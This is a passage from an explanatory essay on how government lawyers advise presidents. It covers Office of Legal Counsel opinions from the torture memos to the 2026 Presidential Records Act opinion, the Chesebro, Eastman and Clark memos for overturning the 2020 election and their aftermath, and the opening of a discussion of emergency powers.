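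The memos also protected the interrogators, even though the OLC itself had disowned the legal analysis in the central one. Before becoming Obama's Attorney General, Eric Holder had called the CIA program unlawful and demanded a "reckoning." In office, he promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the OLC's guidance. He allowed an investigation of interrogators who might have gone beyond that guidance, but it ended in 2012 without charges.

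### Rules against merely plausible advice

In December 2004, 19 former OLC lawyers endorsed "Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel." The first principle, which Maurer quotes, calls for "an accurate and honest appraisal of applicable law," even if it gets in the way of the administration's plans. It rejects the advocate's approach, in which lawyers "craft merely plausible legal arguments" for what the client wants. Under another principle, the office should address the substantial arguments on all sides. The former officials also wanted the OLC to give its advice before the government acts, because lawyers asked afterwards feel pressure to defend what the government has already done.

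David Barron, then acting head of the OLC, set out similar rules in a 2010 best-practices memo. He wrote that the office should give its best understanding of the law, not "an advocate's best defense" of an action it believes is unlawful. Such a defense would deprive the president of critical information and could mislead him about whether the action was legal. The memo was still on the office's website in March 2026.

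By these standards, a colorable argument is not enough for the OLC to approve an action. Bauer, however, has argued that insisting on the best view of the law is unreasonable in many national security crises. This objection has some merit, because a president may have to decide within hours on a question that no court has answered. But an adviser in that position can still say that the argument is weak. Enforcement is the larger problem, because the rules depend on the people who run the office, and after Margolis's decision a lawyer who ignores them has little reason to fear professional discipline.

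### Venezuela and the use of precedent

The OLC's opinion on the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro shows how one opinion can support another. Maurer objected that the office cited only itself on the President's constitutional authority, and found that it did the same elsewhere in the opinion. The office cited its own 1989 memo, not the statute, to argue that the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, did not apply abroad. It cited three of its earlier opinions to argue that the President deserved deference on whether the raid needed military force. In Maurer's view, this amounts to arguing that presidents may do something now because the office said that earlier presidents could do something similar.

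Maurer also thought the lawyers were under pressure to say yes. They signed the opinion one day after a briefing on several of the important facts. By then the military had spent months planning, and a negative answer might have wasted that work.

Maurer concedes, however, that much of the opinion is sound or open to reasonable disagreement, and that citing earlier OLC opinions is not wrong in itself. He also credits the office with disclosing facts that hurt its case. The office admitted that it had seen no intelligence that Venezuela's weapons would soon be used against the United States, and that intelligence agencies had struggled to confirm that Maduro personally directed a drug cartel.

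The office could reply that it was following its own rules. Under Barron's memo, OLC lawyers are supposed to give "great weight" to past opinions. The rule is sensible because every president could ask for a new answer if the office started afresh each time. But precedent restrains presidents only when the earlier opinion found that an action was unlawful. Later lawyers can extend an opinion that approved an action to new facts without asking whether it was right, as the office did with its Libya opinion.

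Officials can also later rely on a remark that an opinion makes in passing. The Venezuela opinion asserts that civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" are taking a direct part in hostilities, so the laws of war permit killing them. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* disputes this, and Maurer notes that the Pentagon's own manual distinguishes war-sustaining activities from direct participation in hostilities. By the OLC's reasoning, an enemy could lawfully kill American civilians for working in an arms factory.

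### The Presidential Records Act

On April 1, 2026, the OLC went further. It concluded that the whole Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and advised the White House that it could stop obeying it. The act, which Congress passed in 1978 after the Watergate scandal, makes presidents' official records the property of the United States and requires presidents to preserve them.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) first recounts that from George Washington until Richard Nixon, presidents treated their papers as their own, and Congress obtained them by negotiating or paying. The office then argues that none of Congress's powers supports the act. In its view, Congress's power to investigate in order to legislate doesn't cover collecting records for posterity, which serves no legislative purpose. By the same reasoning, Congress can't regulate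 the presidency as it does the agencies it creates, because the Constitution created the presidency, and its power to pass laws that help the president carry out his powers doesn't cover a law that restricts him. The office adds that Congress could not seize the papers of Supreme Court justices, and that presidents deserve the same independence.

The history is the strongest part of this argument. In 1992 a federal appeals court agreed that presidents before 1974 had "complete dominion and control" over their papers. But the court was deciding whether the government owed Nixon compensation for taking his papers, not whether Congress had the power to take them. The Supreme Court had already rejected Nixon's constitutional challenge to the law that took them in 1977.

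Shaub (2026), in *A New Low?*, points out a serious omission in the OLC's 52-page opinion, which never mentions the Constitution's Property Clause. That clause lets Congress make rules about property that belongs to the United States, and the Justice Department relied mainly on it when defending the earlier law against Nixon. Shaub, a law professor who used to work at the OLC, accepts that the clause does not settle who owns a president's papers. But an adviser who follows the 2004 principles would have to discuss it. The OLC had also told Congress in 1978 that it was "clear" that Congress could legislate to preserve historically valuable presidential papers.

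When historians and other groups sued, Justice Department lawyers had to defend the opinion in court. They argued that Congress's power to help carry out executive functions does not let it pass a law that burdens the president. According to Shaub, they cited only the OLC's opinion for this principle. On May 20, 2026, Judge John Bates found that the act was probably constitutional and ordered most White House staff to comply with it. Bates relied on the Property Clause and on Congress's power to pass necessary and proper laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *American Historical Association v. Trump*.

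By then the opinion had been in use for seven weeks. Within days of its release, White House lawyers issued looser rules on keeping text messages and other electronic records, IBTimes UK reported in *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?*. A court order cannot restore any message deleted before it was issued. The order also does not directly bind the President or Vice President, according to Finet in *Judge Orders White House Staff to Comply With Record Retention Law*.

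The plaintiffs in one of the cases allege that the White House first decided the act was unconstitutional, then asked the OLC for an opinion to that effect. If so, the office was acting as an advocate. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer, gave a more sympathetic account in NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), describing the move as part of a long effort to cut back laws passed after Watergate. The appeals court seemed doubtful when it heard the case on October 16. Its judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on a president's authority over his work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

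### Advisers outside the government

Executive privilege is the president's right to withhold certain information from Congress and the courts. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (August 10, 2026) concludes that the privilege can cover conversations with people outside the executive branch. The conversation must concern an official presidential decision, involve the president or his direct advisers, and be confidential. The office reasons that presidents need candid advice from whoever can give it. Andrew Jackson had his "Kitchen Cabinet" of friends, and Grover Cleveland consulted the banker J. P. Morgan during a gold shortage in 1895.

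This argument is more respectable than the one about presidential records. Shaub told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that it was "not inconsistent" with past positions. But Executive Functions criticized the OLC for overstating its support. The OLC claimed that courts "have recognized" that the privilege covers private advisers, when no court has decided the point. It also cited its own April opinion on presidential records for the history of the privilege, less than three months after Judge Bates rejected that opinion's conclusion.

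Observers disagreed about whether the August opinion would help the White House. Democrats were planning to subpoena companies and private citizens if they won control of Congress in November, and Shaub told Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026) that the opinion could be "a pretty significant weapon" against such investigations. Executive Functions expected it to provide a talking point at most, because neither party in Congress defers to the other side's lawyers and courts would have no reason to either. The opinion probably won't persuade Congress or the courts, but a witness who wants to resist a subpoena can still cite it, and litigation over the claim could outlast the investigation.

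### Libya and the choice of lawyer

Presidents of both parties have looked for the legal answer they wanted. In March 2011 President Obama joined a bombing campaign in Libya without authorization from Congress. The OLC advised that he could start it. But the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 statute, requires a president to end unauthorized "hostilities" after 60 days, and the campaign was still going on when that deadline passed in May.

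Caroline Krass, the acting head of the OLC, thought that the American operations were hostilities and that Obama therefore had to stop them or scale them back. The Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, agreed. Bauer, then White House counsel, and Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, thought the operations were not hostilities. Obama adopted Bauer and Koh's view, as Charlie Savage revealed in the *New York Times* that June. Koh told the Senate that the mission was limited, that no American troops were fighting on the ground, and that there was little risk of escalation. The argument was colorable because the statute does not define "hostilities," but it was harder to accept while American drones were still firing missiles.

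The OLC usually collects the views of other government lawyers and then decides the question. This time, Savage reported, the White House gathered the competing views and Obama chose among them. A president has the authority to overrule the OLC. But if he can consult several lawyers and adopt whichever answer he prefers, one lawyer's approval gives the public little evidence that the action is lawful.

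### Does the OLC constrain presidents?

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued in 2010 that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) was too political to be trusted to judge a president's powers. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked there, replied that the office had strong traditions of independence and rarely abandoned its own precedents. Morrison worried about Libya because Obama had bypassed the process that made those traditions work.

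Goldsmith also thinks that government lawyers can restrain a president, and his own experience is some of the best evidence. In March 2004 he and James Comey, the deputy attorney general, refused to approve part of a secret surveillance program. President Bush renewed the program without them, but agreed to change it after they and the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) prepared to resign. Their legal judgment mattered, although Bush may have agreed mainly because mass resignations would have been a scandal in an election year.

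Renan (2017), in *The Law Presidents Make*, argues that the usual picture of the OLC as a kind of court inside the executive branch was accurate only briefly. Legal review has since become more informal and spread among lawyers in many offices, who work closely with policymakers. In her view, presidents use legal review to help them govern, so it was never an outside check on them. Deborah Pearlstein, another law professor, is more hopeful that government lawyers can restrain presidents, but thinks this depends on professional norms that need institutional support. She has also suggested that later administrations openly mark some past actions as examples never to follow, because a discredited precedent otherwise remains available.

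Published opinions cannot settle the dispute. Most of them approve what the president wants to do, but this may make the office look weaker than it is, because an official who hears an informal "no" may drop the plan before anyone writes an opinion. On the other hand, an official who expects a "no" may never ask, and nobody can count those cases either.

In *Political Threads in Legal Tapestry*, Steel used machine learning to look for signs of partisanship and ideology in 12,879 pages of OLC opinions from 1934 to 2022. He found a significant gap between the language of opinions written under Democratic and Republican presidents. One of the sharpest differences concerned executive power. Republican administrations were more likely to use language associated with broad presidential authority, and they linked executive power more closely with words about violence, the armed forces and nationalism.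 Neither party consistently associated executive power more with the language of democracy. The overall gap had grown little in recent years, even as American politics became more polarized.

These findings make it hard to believe that the OLC is entirely neutral, but they don't show that politics decides its answers. Two lawyers can describe presidential power differently and still agree on whether an order is legal. Presidents also face different problems, and one who asks more questions about war will receive more opinions about the armed forces. The gap grew only to a limited extent as the parties moved apart, which suggests that something, perhaps professional habit or respect for precedent, kept the office from following them.

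Steel's data end before Trump's second term, when the conditions that Morrison and Goldsmith relied on weakened. Executive Functions describes an administration that chose senior lawyers for personal loyalty, removed or marginalized those who disagreed, and largely ignored the OLC for most of 2025. That changed in August, when a new head took over the office as preparations for the boat strikes accelerated. The White House had not needed the OLC's permission for much of what it did that year, but soldiers about to kill people at sea had reason to want a legal opinion.

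## How was the legal case for overturning the 2020 election built, and why did it fail?

Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election by 306 electoral votes to 232. Over the next two months, a few lawyers developed a legal argument for keeping Donald Trump in office. Most of them were outside the government, and the officials whose help they needed had lawyers of their own. Congressional investigators and courts later obtained many of the memos and emails behind the argument, which show how it grew from a reasonable point about deadlines into a claim that the vice president alone could choose the president.

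Americans vote for 538 electors, divided among the states, who then vote for president. In 2020 the electors met in their own states on December 14. Their certificates go to Congress, which meets on January 6 with the vice president presiding as President of the Senate. Under the Twelfth Amendment, the President of the Senate "shall... open all the certificates and the votes shall then be counted." The Electoral Count Act of 1887 set the rest of the procedure. Members of Congress could object to a state's votes, and the two houses would then debate and vote separately. If the houses disagreed about which of two rival slates of electors to count, the slate certified by the state's governor prevailed.

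### From a precaution to a plan

Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer advising the Trump campaign in Wisconsin, argued on November 18 that a court, or perhaps a state legislature, could settle a disputed result as late as January 6 (Chesebro, 2020, *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes*). He concluded that Trump's electors should meet and vote on December 14 even if Trump was behind, so that a later ruling in his favor would not come too late.

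Chesebro's precedent was Hawaii in 1960. The governor had certified that Richard Nixon won the state by 141 votes, but John F. Kennedy's electors voted on the appointed day anyway. After a recount, a court found that Kennedy had won. The governor signed a new certificate, which reached Congress on the morning of January 6, and Nixon, presiding as vice president, had Hawaii's votes counted for Kennedy. Chesebro's advice was sensible for a candidate with a recount pending. Two liberal commentators, Van Jones and Lawrence Lessig, had recommended the same precaution in Pennsylvania, when they thought Biden might be the one who needed more time.

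By December 6 Chesebro had a second use for the electors. *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14* (Chesebro, 2020) explained how the campaign might keep Biden below the 270 votes he needed even if Trump had won nothing in court. The plan required Trump's electors to vote in all six contested states, and each state to have at least one pending lawsuit that "might plausibly" cost Biden its votes. Vice President Mike Pence would also have to claim on January 6 that he alone could count the votes, whatever the Electoral Count Act provided.

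Chesebro calculated that if Pence set aside the six states' 79 electoral votes, Biden would never be ahead in the count. Biden would trail 12–0 when the alphabetical count reached Arizona, because Alabama and Alaska had voted for Trump, and 232–227 at the end. He would then have to ask the Supreme Court to intervene.

Chesebro called the strategy "bold, controversial" and did not firmly recommend it. He conceded that the Supreme Court would likely rule that Congress, not the vice president, resolves disputes over electoral votes. But he expected the strategy to keep public attention on Trump's allegations until then and give the campaign more time to win its lawsuits. A colorable argument was enough for that, since it had to hold up for only a few weeks.

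Three days later, Chesebro (2020), in *Statutory Requirements for December 14 Electoral Votes*, went through the rules in each state. He acknowledged that none of them had certified Trump's electors. He saw no difficulty in Arizona or Wisconsin, but called Nevada "very problematic," because its secretary of state had to oversee the vote and was supposed to accept only votes for the winner. Chesebro suggested that the electors could "perhaps arguably" meet without the secretary of state.

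Trump's electors met on December 14 in the six states and in New Mexico. In several states they signed certificates declaring that they were the "duly elected and qualified" electors, according to Just Security's *Comprehensive Timeline on False Electors Scheme in 2020 Presidential Election*. The electors in Pennsylvania and New Mexico instead wrote that their votes should count only if someone with authority later recognized them, which was all that Chesebro's November argument had required.

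### Eastman's arithmetic

John Eastman, the law professor who had argued for years against birthright citizenship, based a plan for January 6 on the rival certificates. *January 6 scenario* (Eastman, 2020), a two-page memo he sent to a Trump adviser on December 23, began from the premise that seven states had "transmitted dual slates of electors." Under the plan, Pence would announce when he reached Arizona that he had more than one slate, and would put the state off until the end. He would do the same with the other six states, then declare that because of the disputes, none of the seven had validly appointed any electors.

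Biden had won all 84 electoral votes in the seven states. Excluding them would leave 454 of the 538 votes. The Twelfth Amendment requires a majority of the "electors appointed," which would then be 228. Trump's 232 votes would be enough, while Biden's total would fall from 306 to 222. Eastman wrote that Pence then "gavels President Trump as re-elected."

Eastman expected Democrats to object that a winner still needed 270 electoral votes. Pence could then agree and announce that nobody had won, which would send the choice to the House of Representatives. Each state's delegation would have one vote there, and Republicans controlled 26 of the 50.

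Eastman offered both routes because both ended with Trump as president, but they contradict each other. Trump wins with 232 votes only if the seven states appointed no electors. The majority needed to win stays at 270 only if those states did appoint electors, and then Pence would need a reason not to count the electors they had certified.

In early January he wrote a six-page version, also headed *January 6 scenario* (Eastman, 2021), with nine possible outcomes.

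| What Pence does | What happens next | Winner, according to Eastman |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the certified votes | Nobody makes a valid objection | Biden, 306–232 |
| Lets the two houses decide | Both choose Biden's electors | Biden, 306–232 |
| Lets the two houses decide | They disagree, so the governors' certificates prevail | Biden, 306–232 |
| Lets the two houses decide | Senators filibuster until the Senate ends the debate | Biden, 306–232 |
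| Decides alone | He counts Trump electors certified by state legislatures | Trump, if those states have at least 38 votes |
| Decides alone | He counts neither slate and treats the seven states as having appointed no electors | Trump, 232–222 |
| Decides alone | He counts neither slate, but 270 votes are still needed, so the House chooses | Trump, with 26 delegations |
| Adjourns so that state legislatures can investigate | They find too little fraud to change the result | Biden |
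| Adjourns so that state legislatures can investigate | They find enough fraud and certify Trump's electors | Trump |

Biden wins whenever Pence leaves the decision to Congress, and Trump wins only if Pence overrides the Electoral Count Act. In both memos, Eastman advised Pence to act "without asking for permission" from Congress or the courts, and predicted that judges would dismiss any lawsuit as raising a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the other branches.

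### Real doubts, wrong conclusions

The Twelfth Amendment does not specify who counts the votes, and others had noticed this before Eastman. In the Claremont Review of Books, he quoted an article on Thomas Jefferson's election by Bruce Ackerman, the Yale critic of the OLC, and David Fontana, who wrote that the text leaves the vice president's further powers "hidden in the passive voice." Even J. Michael Luttig, a conservative former judge who rejected Eastman's plan, testified to the House committee investigating January 6 that scholars would once have used early precedents to argue for some substantive vice-presidential authority (CNN, *January 6 Committee Hearings Continue*, 2022).

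Even if the vice president does the counting, that does not give him the power to decide which votes are valid. Leaving out 84 electoral votes is also hard to reconcile with the Twelfth Amendment's command that the votes "shall then be counted." Eastman had recognized the problem himself in October 2020, when he commented on a draft letter to Trump that nothing in the amendment suggests that the President of the Senate "gets to make the determination on his own."

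His memos relied on the precedents of John Adams and Thomas Jefferson, who as vice presidents presided over the electoral counts that made them president. Jefferson counted Georgia's votes for himself despite a technical defect in the state's certificate. But nobody disputed that he had won Georgia, and he claimed no power to reject electors or resolve disputes.

Scholars had also questioned the Electoral Count Act long before 2020. In his November memo, Chesebro cited articles from 2002 and 2016, as well as the Harvard professor Laurence Tribe, who had written that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one carries out a constitutional duty. If that is right, the power belongs to the Congress sitting at the time. Chesebro drew roughly this conclusion in November, when he argued that the new Senate could set its own rules for deciding challenges, but less than three weeks later he assigned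 the power to Pence. Eastman objected that the act has the two houses decide separately, while the Twelfth Amendment mentions only a joint session. At most, that is a reason for the houses to decide together. In any case, the new Congress adopted a resolution on January 3, 2021, that provided for the usual procedure.

The Hawaii precedent supports having electors vote as a precaution before a dispute is settled, but little else. Kennedy's electors counted because a court found that he had won and the governor certified them. No court or governor had done the same for Trump's electors in any of the seven states. Nixon also awarded the votes to his opponent, nobody objected, and he said he was acting "without the intent of establishing a precedent."

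On December 19, Eastman wrote that Trump's electors would be "dead on arrival in Congress" unless state legislatures certified them, according to a news report quoted by the Election Law Blog. Four days later, no legislature had done so, but he took a different view. In an email exchange with Chesebro about whether Congress should hold hearings (Eastman and Chesebro 2020, *Draft 2, with edits*), he thought them unnecessary because the existence of multiple slates showed that both were uncertain, and "That should be enough." The campaign had helped to create the second slates that he was now citing as evidence of a dispute.

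Eastman also worried that hearings on the constitutionality of the Electoral Count Act "could invite counter views," which an adviser who wanted to know whether the argument was right would have welcomed. He thought it better for Pence to "act boldly and be challenged," because the courts would probably decline to hear the challenge.

### Eastman's defense

Eastman has a better defense than the two-page memo suggests. He told CNN that the memo was only a preliminary draft, according to the account in the Claremont Review of Books, and he gave the network the longer version, in which Biden wins in five of the nine outcomes. At a White House meeting on January 4, he advised against having Pence reject electors outright. He preferred a ten-day pause for state legislatures to investigate, and Biden would have taken office if they had found nothing serious. Officials and judges in several states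 had changed voting procedures during the pandemic, and courts had dismissed many of Trump's lawsuits without reaching the evidence. No court had defined the vice president's role in the count. A client is entitled to know all the options, and lawyers may become timid if a state can disbar them for advice on an unsettled question.

This is a good defense of writing the longer memo, but a weaker one of what Eastman asked Pence to do. Eastman admitted that even the pause would violate the Electoral Count Act, and that most of the Republican majorities in the disputed states' legislatures had signaled that they did not plan to change the result. A Nevada judge had also reviewed the testimony that Trump's electors gathered and found that they had proved none of their claims, so not every court had avoided the evidence. On January 5, Eastman dropped the milder proposal. According to Pence's counsel,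 Greg Jacob, Eastman opened their meeting that day by saying, "I'm here to request that you reject the electors."

### Jacob's rebuttal

When Pence first asked about his powers in late 2020, Jacob wrote a memo that set out the historical debate without taking a side, according to a *Politico* report quoted by the Election Law Blog. He rejected the theory only after a month of research.

On January 5, *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (Jacob, 2021) listed four ways the ten-day pause would break the law. Pence would take states out of alphabetical order, fail to call for objections, send the dispute to state legislatures when the act gave it to Congress, and recess for longer than the act allowed. Jacob also quoted Joseph Bradley, the Supreme Court justice who cast the deciding vote on the commission that settled the disputed election of 1876. Bradley had concluded that the President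 of the Senate's powers were "merely ministerial." On January 4, a federal judge in Washington had described a similar theory about state legislatures as "somewhere between a willful misreading of the Constitution and fantasy."

Jacob thought that if a state legislature had certified a rival slate, there would be a "strong argument" that Congress had to consider it and a "reasonable argument" that the legislature's choice deserved extra weight, but no legislature had certified one. The only argument he called "colorable" was that courts might treat the matter as a political question and refuse to decide it. That argument concerned whether anyone could stop Pence, not whether he would be acting lawfully. Jacob expected Pence to lose in court. If the courts stayed out, Pence would face both houses of Congress and most of the state legislatures "with no neutral arbiter available to break the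 impasse."

Jacob testified the following year that he had pressed Eastman on how the Supreme Court would vote. Eastman first suggested that Pence might lose only 7–2, then conceded he would lose 9–0. Jacob also asked whether Al Gore could have used the same power in 2000, or Kamala Harris could in 2024. By his account, Eastman said that neither could, then added, "But I think you should do it today."

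Jacob is the source for the concession about the Supreme Court, which concerned only the outright rejection of electors. Eastman still defended the pause. The two men argued about the pause by email during the attack on the Capitol, while Jacob was being moved to safety (Eastman and Jacob, 2021, *Pennsylvania letter*). Eastman thought a pause had "a fair chance" of surviving in court, and accused Jacob of "sticking with minor procedural statutes while the Constitution is being shredded." He pointed to Abraham Lincoln, who had suspended habeas corpus while Congress was out of session. Jacob replied that Lincoln had submitted his decision to Congress as soon as it returned, and that Eastman was defending a "results oriented position that you would never support if attempted by the opposition."

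Jacob then asked whether Eastman had told Trump that the vice president could not decide the election alone. "He's been so advised," Eastman answered, adding that it was hard to get Trump to change course. Even after the riot, Eastman asked Pence's office for "one more relatively minor violation" of the act.

### The draft letter to Georgia

Eastman's plan would have been much stronger if a state legislature had certified Trump's electors. Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the Justice Department's civil division, tried to bring that about. On December 28, he sent his superiors *Two Urgent Action Items* (Clark, 2020), which included a draft letter to Georgia's governor and legislative leaders. The letter urged the legislature to meet in special session and consider which electors to support. Clark called it a "proof of concept" and proposed sending versions to other states.

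Clark's legal argument had some authority behind it. The Constitution has each state appoint electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct," and in 1892 the Supreme Court had described that power in sweeping terms. Clark inferred that Georgia's legislature could call itself into session even if the state constitution required the governor's approval. This was a strong version of the theory that state legislatures alone control federal elections. He also cited a federal statute that let legislatures appoint electors after an election had "failed to make a choice." But Georgia had made a choice and counted the votes three times. The Constitution also lets Congress fix the date for choosing electors, so a legislature cannot wait for the result and then choose again. Wisconsin's legislature had received similar advice from its own staff in November, when Gallagher (2020), in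 *Presidential electors*, told the speaker of the state assembly that legislators could decide how to select electors but could not affect the selection after the election.

The draft's factual claims were worse. It said the department had "identified significant concerns that may have impacted the outcome" in Georgia and other states, but on December 1 Attorney General William Barr had said the department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. The letter would have put a federal law enforcement agency's word behind the claim that something had gone wrong, which a private lawyer's memo could not do. Clark wrote that he saw "no valid downsides" to sending it, although he had put it together quickly and had not yet checked the citations.

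Richard Donoghue, the acting deputy attorney general, answered that evening that there was "no chance" he would sign. Jeffrey Rosen, the acting attorney general, also refused. Trump then considered giving Rosen's job to Clark, who was willing to send the letter. At an Oval Office meeting on January 3, Donoghue and Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told Trump they would resign if he appointed Clark, and Donoghue warned that the rest of the department's leaders would follow. Trump left Rosen in place, and the letter never went out.

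### Weak law or unwilling people?

The plan failed because people refused to carry it out, though the weakness of the legal case made refusing easier. Chesebro had designed the plan to work even if the Supreme Court eventually rejected it, and Eastman was counting on the courts not to rule at all. A judge could have done little in the minutes between Pence's announcement and the declaration of a winner. Pence also seems to have decided before he had a full legal analysis. Jacob testified that Pence's "first instinct" was that no one person could have such a power, least of all a candidate on the ballot.

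Still, the law affected what people were willing to do. If Georgia's legislature had certified a slate, Pence's own lawyer would have told him there was a strong argument for sending both slates to Congress. Donoghue and Engel would have found it harder to threaten to resign over an accurate letter. Pence also got advice from people who did not want Trump's approval. Besides Jacob, he consulted Luttig and former Vice President Dan Quayle, who both thought he had no power to change the result.

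Most of Trump's nominated electors agreed to sign the certificates, and Chesebro had suggested presenting the vote to the public as "a routine measure." An elector who heard only about the Hawaii precedent had little reason to suspect that Pence might use the certificates without any court ruling. The legal argument was most persuasive to people who saw its modest version and had no independent lawyer, and it failed with officials who understood what they were being asked to do and could get a second opinion. An AI could have drafted all of these documents, but the plan would still have needed Rosen to sign the letter and Pence to preside over the count.

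Nobody knows what would have happened if Pence had agreed. Majorities in both houses opposed the plan, and the Supreme Court might have acted within days. But Jacob told Eastman that if the courts declined to rule, the dispute might "have to be decided in the streets."

### Sanctions, prosecutions and pardons

The first court to examine the plan closely was deciding whether Eastman could withhold his emails from the House committee as privileged. The privilege does not protect communications that further a crime. In March 2022 Judge David Carter found it "more likely than not" that Trump and Eastman had "dishonestly conspired to obstruct the joint session of Congress," words that Representative Liz Cheney later read at a hearing, according to GPB. Carter called the plan "a coup in search of a legal theory." His finding of a conspiracy was made under a civil standard of proof and was not a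 criminal conviction.

After a 34-day trial, a California State Bar judge found Eastman culpable on 10 of 11 charges in March 2024 and recommended disbarment. A review panel agreed in June 2025, and the State Bar of California (2025) later defended the panel's opinion before the state's supreme court. The opinion, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Eastman's Free Speech Argument Rejected by State Bar Panel* (2025), distinguished "cutting-edge legal theories" from cases built on speculation and "a disingenuous take on the law." The California Supreme Court disbarred him on April 15, 2026.

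In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Eastman has asked the US Supreme Court to reverse that decision. He argues that California punished him for legal advice and political speech, and that the review panel acknowledged the strictest constitutional test without applying it. A writer in the Daily Journal replied that the case concerned dishonesty, not zealous advocacy. That is closer to what the State Bar Court found, since the charges it upheld rested largely on false and misleading statements. The decision therefore gives other lawyers less reason to fear discipline for advancing a weak theory honestly. By November 3, 2026, the justices had asked for a response but had not agreed to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Supreme Court Seeks Response to John Eastman's Disbarment Petition* (2026).

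Chesebro pleaded guilty in Georgia in October 2023 to conspiring to file false documents, and New York disbarred him in 2025 because of that plea. Before pleading guilty, he had planned to argue that he believed the Electoral Count Act permitted a contingent slate of electors (Chesebro 2023, *Consolidated Motions in Limine*). Just Security pointed out that he had called the act unconstitutional in 2020, and that Congress would have had to violate the act to count Trump's electors.

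In July 2025 a disciplinary board in Washington, D.C., recommended disbarring Clark, whom Trump had by then brought back into government. On May 13, 2026, the Justice Department sued the city's disciplinary authorities over their efforts to penalize federal officials (De Haan, 2026, *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*). The attorneys general of 20 states objected to the department's attempt to halt Clark's case, warning that it would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local discipline (Law360, *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*).

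The main criminal cases ended without a trial. A federal grand jury indicted Trump in August 2023, but the Supreme Court ruled the next year that he was immune from prosecution for his discussions with Justice Department officials, including those in the Clark episode. Prosecutors dropped the rest of the case after he won the 2024 election. Georgia had charged Trump, Eastman, Clark, Chesebro and 15 others. An appeals court disqualified the prosecutor over a personal relationship with a colleague, and her replacement dropped the case in November 2025. In Michigan, a judge dismissed charges against 15 of Trump's electors because prosecutors had not shown that the electors intended to defraud anyone.

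In November 2025, Trump pardoned Eastman, Chesebro, Clark and dozens of others. None of these three faced federal charges, and presidential pardons do not cover bar discipline or state prosecutions, such as the one Wisconsin began against Chesebro in 2024 over the electors there. Eastman's most serious formal penalty has been the loss of his law license, which became final in California more than five years after he wrote the memos.

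### The Electoral Count Reform Act

Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022, with votes from both parties. The act describes the vice president's role as "solely ministerial" and denies the vice president any power to accept or reject electors or resolve disputes over them. It also repealed the provision Clark had relied on, which covered elections that had "failed to make a choice." States must now appoint electors under laws they passed before election day, and can extend voting only after an extraordinary and catastrophic event.

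The act also makes a second slate much less useful. Congress must treat the governor's certificate as conclusive unless a court orders a change, and candidates can take certification disputes to a three-judge federal court, with a fast route to the Supreme Court. An objection in Congress now needs the support of a fifth of each house, up from one member of each. If Congress upholds an objection that a state's electors were not lawfully certified, the number needed for a majority falls accordingly. This rule resembles Eastman's reading of "electors appointed," except that both houses must agree to exclude a state's electors.

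The new act is open to the same constitutional doubts as the old one. A vice president who believed that the Twelfth Amendment gave him the final decision could call the 2022 act unconstitutional, and a future Congress could claim the right to ignore it. But the vice president would be defying a recent and explicit statute, and could not cite an unclear passage from 1887 in his defense. Nobody has yet tested the act in a disputed election. On January 6, 2025, Vice President Harris presided over the count of electoral votes in the election she had lost, and no member of Congress objected.

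## What happens when claims of emergency power are tested?

Pence refused to act on Eastman's theory, so no court had to stop him. But when presidents claim emergency powers, subordinates usually carry out their orders, and a court or legislature has to test the claim while the order is in effect. Many of these claims fail, but some last long enough for the president to get much of what he wanted.

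### Where emergency powers come from

A president can claim inherent power, which comes directly from the US Constitution, or power that Congress has delegated by statute for emergencies. The Constitution has no general emergency clause, but it allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during a rebellion or invasion, and lets Congress provide for calling out the militia. Judges accept that a president may repel a sudden attack. Lawyers dispute how much further inherent power goes, so modern presidents mostly rely on statutes.

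The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define the term. A declaration gives the president access to more than a hundred powers in other statutes, some of which add their own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), for example, requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

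Judges have several reasons to defer to a president who says there is an emergency. Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, collected them in a concurrence to Elrod's opinion in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026). The Supreme Court observed in 1827 that evidence of a coming invasion might fall short of strict proof, and that disclosing it might reveal state secrets. In 1948 the Court let the government treat a German as an enemy alien three years after Germany surrendered, because judges had "neither technical competence nor official responsibility" for deciding when the danger had passed. Ho concluded that judges cannot review a president's finding of an invasion at all.

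Few judges go that far. Ho's reasons are strong when the dispute is about facts, such as whether an armed group is gathering at the border, because the president has intelligence that judges lack. They are much weaker when the dispute is about what a statute means.

### Jackson's three categories

Courts still use Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, as their main guide to claims of emergency power. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on no statute. A government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment limited a president's power in an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 on June 2. Jackson, in a concurring opinion, sorted presidential actions by what Congress had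 said about them:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight," where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
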